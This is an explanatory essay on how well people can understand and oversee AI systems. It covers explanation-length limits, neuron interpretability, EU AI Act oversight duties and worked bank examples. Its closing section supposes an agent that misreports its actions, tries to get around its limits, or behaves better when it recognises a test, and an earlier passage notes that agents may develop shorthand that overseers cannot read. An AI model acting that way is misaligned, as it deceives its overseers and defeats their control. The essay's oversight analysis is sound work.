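Suppose the shortest recipe for a good answer to some prompt is 10,000 bits long, and that answer can be encoded in 4,000 bits using the model's probabilities. A completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to that prompt then needs at least about 6,000 bits. At 7 bits per character, that is about 860 characters, or fewer than 200 words.

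The theorem isn't very restrictive for a single short answer. The shortest recipe for an answer is never much longer than the answer, because a recipe can spell the answer out, and anyone could read 200 words. For the lending model, which either approves or declines, the theorem sets no meaningful minimum length for explaining one decision. It becomes restrictive for large outputs, such as images, and for a single explanation of the whole model, which has to cover a huge number of prompts.

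The definition of complete faithfulness is also narrower than it sounds. "The model always declines this applicant" would be a completely faithful explanation of that one decision because it gives the probability of both outputs, even though it contains no reason. The definition covers the network's internal activity only if we count that activity as part of the output.

The proof also doesn't show that real settings are complex enough to cause trouble. Suzuki and Wang say that nobody can realistically calculate this complexity, and they treat the claim that it is high enough as a hypothesis. Their evidence is that programs wrote poor text until large language models arrived, which suggests that no short program can write well.

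### Do these limits rule out useful explanations?

Neither argument rules out a partial explanation that is correct about one question. Both concern completely accurate explanations, and Suzuki and Wang leave the limits on less faithful ones to future work. They also allow an exception when people will accept worse performance, because a simple model can then replace the complex one and serve as its own explanation.

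A tester can check by experiment whether a partial explanation leaves out anything important. For the mortgage model, the tester could keep the two named variables fixed and replace the other 98 with values from randomly chosen applicants. If the decision stays the same in 97 of 100 trials, the two variables are nearly enough to determine it. If it stays the same in only 60, the explanation is clear but leaves out too much.

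### Experiments that physicists couldn't follow

Mario Krenn's research group uses AI to design quantum physics experiments. Krenn recalls that understanding the designs often took days or weeks, "if we understood them at all" (University of Tübingen, *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics*, 2026).

To address this, Sören Arlt and colleagues in his group trained a language model to write Python code instead of producing a single design. The code generates a whole family of related experiments, including larger versions of the same one. A single design doesn't show which of its details matter, but code that generates many designs has to include what they have in common. Physicists can read the repeated structures in the code and try the rule on a new problem. This may be the most promising aid when a concept is missing, because physicists get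 the idea in a form they can run and change.

The code generates the designs, so it can't misrepresent how they are built, but it doesn't show how the language model came up with the code. The university's account also relies on the group's own experience. A stronger test would compare physicists who read the code with others who study only the finished designs.

Physicists can sometimes do without this understanding. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone quotes the theoretical physicist David Sutherland, who ranks reproducibility above interpretability. Others can repeat a calculation or build an experiment and see whether it works as predicted. A bank can't check its decision to decline an applicant in this way.

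### AI systems that build AI systems

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West expect the gap to grow. Tech Edition's *Microsoft warns that understanding of AI may be slipping* reports their concern that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems in cycles that "can outpace human understanding and unfold in high-dimensional spaces that resist intuition". TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up* reports that they also warn that agents that work with someone for a long time may build detailed models of that person's preferences and fears, while people understand the agents less and less.

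*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an argument by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues that efficient coordination between agents conflicts with legibility. Agents that work together may develop compressed signals and shorthand that save effort but are harder for people to read. Horvitz and West want researchers to encourage communication that people can still understand.

These arguments explain how understanding could fall behind, but they don't show that it has. A developer could check by giving readers the same comprehension test on each new version of a system. If scores fall while the readers and displays stay the same, understanding of that system is falling behind.

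### Are networks more readable than people thought?

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful. In his 15 October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he disputes the usual view that superposition makes single neurons hard to read.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* describes Cammarata's main example, a neuron in an early image model that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Researchers had taken it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a pointed V shape, because it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. He calls the pattern recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains offshoots of one concept during training.

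According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, by 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using newer AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the same was true of roughly 90% of "neuron poles", a term that apparently means a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately.

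With a sample of 500, chance would move the 70% by only about 4 points either way. The bigger uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines this too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like mixtures. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading the figures as a rise from 1.7% to 90%, because they aren't directly comparable. In a fairer test, people would use each label to predict how the neuron responds to new inputs, and a comparison group would see uninformative examples.

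Nanda also objects that understanding single neurons doesn't give a complete picture, because neurons may do something different in combination. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, too many for anyone to check by reading. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out what remains to be shown after someone has named a neuron: that the network uses the information, what the neuron does with it, and how the neuron's role fits with those of other neurons. Experiments can also mislead, because when researchers switch off part of a network, later parts sometimes compensate. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that the part was unimportant.

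If Cammarata is right, people are missing fewer of the concepts they need to read a network than researchers had feared. Displays of single neurons would then be more useful, but there would be just as many interactions and just as much material to study.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy. Under Article 13, providers must make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limits and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm.

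Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

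The Act doesn't require overseers to understand everything a system computes, so Suzuki and Wang's theorem doesn't make compliance impossible. But the Act does assume that a suitable person with suitable tools can interpret the output correctly and recognise when something is wrong, which may be false for some systems. It sets no comprehension test, so a bank could supply thorough instructions and a chart without checking whether its officers can do what Article 14 describes. Being aware of overreliance also isn't enough to prevent it.

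### A decision procedure

The following steps can show whether people's reading is good enough for a particular job:

1. State the claim that the reader must verify. "The officer understands the model" is too vague to test. "The officer notices when a wrong entry has changed the decision" isn't.
2. Set a pass mark before seeing any results, based on the harm from missed errors and false alarms. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that human-centric AI requires a minimum level of human understanding, and a pass mark makes such a minimum concrete.
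3. Test people like the intended readers on cases where the tester knows the answer.
4. Give the same cases to similar people who don't see the explanation.
5. Rely on the explanation only if readers who see it reach the pass mark and clearly do better than those who don't. If both groups pass equally well, people can do the job without it.

If readers fail, the pattern of their mistakes may point to a better aid. Each new display needs new cases and, ideally, a limit on the number of attempts, because a bank that keeps testing displays will eventually see one pass by luck. If no aid works, there are four other options:

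- Narrow the claim to something readers can verify.
- Simplify the system, even at some cost in accuracy.
- Replace reading with behavioural tests, which check what the system does on many inputs, or with a formal proof that it always obeys a rule.
- Restrict where the system may be used or what it may do alone.

### The lending model

Suppose the bank wants officers to catch decisions that a typing error has changed. It expects 100 such decisions among 10,000 applications a year and can correct 25 of them through appeals, so the officers must catch at least 75%. The bank requires the whole 95% interval for the share they catch to be above 75%, and allows them to wrongly flag no more than 10% of sound decisions.

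Forty officers with the chart each judge six faulty applications mixed with sound ones, and together they catch 197 of the 240 errors (82%). Another 40 officers without the chart catch 149 (62%). Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same officer, the 95% confidence interval for the first group is 76% to 88%, and the chart raises the detection rate by about 10 to 30 percentage points. If both groups flag 6% of the sound applications, the officers pass.

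The bank then tests the harder claim that officers can tell when the model is at fault. It trains a copy that penalises recent job changes far too heavily. Officers with the chart flag 31% of the resulting bad decisions, compared with 29% for officers without it. The long bar for time in current job doesn't reveal the fault, so making the bar clearer wouldn't help.

The bank can limit the officers' job to checking entries and look for faults in the model in other ways. It could compare predicted with actual repayment among recent job-changers, though it has repayment records only for people it approved. It could also switch to a model that adds up one curve per variable, so that specialists can inspect the curve for time in current job and correct it.

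Some rules are open to proof. Take the rule that an extra missed payment never raises the score. If the bank rounds the inputs and allows 200 incomes, 100 levels of debt payment, 41 lengths of time in a job, 25 numbers of missed payments and 50 loan sizes, there are

200 × 100 × 41 × 25 × 50 ≈ 1.03 billion

possible applications. A computer can run a small network on all of them and check every case. That would prove the rule for the rounded inputs, without anyone reading the network, but not that the scores are fair or accurate. Until the bank has tested how the model treats recent job-changers, it could restrict the model's use by having officers decide those applications without the score.

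### A long-running agent

Suppose an AI agent spends three weeks reorganising the bank's loan files and takes 40,000 actions. An auditor has to verify that the agent didn't alter any customer's repayment record. Reading the log at 10 seconds an action would take 111 hours.

One altered record could do serious harm, so the bank requires auditors to find all 60 alterations it plants in copies of the log. Auditors who missed even 5% of such alterations would rarely pass. Auditors with an ordinary text search find 33. Those with an AI assistant find 51, which is much better but still fails. Most of the alterations they miss are in messages full of the agent's own shorthand. Requiring plain messages might raise the score, though the agent could still misreport what it did in plain language.

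The bank can check this claim without anyone reading the log. An ordinary program can compare every repayment record before and after the three weeks and list the differences. Giving the agent read-only access to those records would be better still. Engineers may be able to prove that the access controls block every attempt to change a record, because those controls are far simpler than the agent.

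Neither measure can verify that the agent wasn't trying to get around its limits. The bank could test a copy of the agent by giving it an apparent chance to break a rule, but an agent that recognises a test may behave better than it does at work. TechRadar lists models' growing awareness of evaluation environments as a concern. If auditors can't verify the agent's aims by reading, the bank has to limit the harm the agent could do whatever its aims are. The bank can keep backups outside the agent's reach, require a person's approval for deletions, and end each run after a day instead of three weeks.
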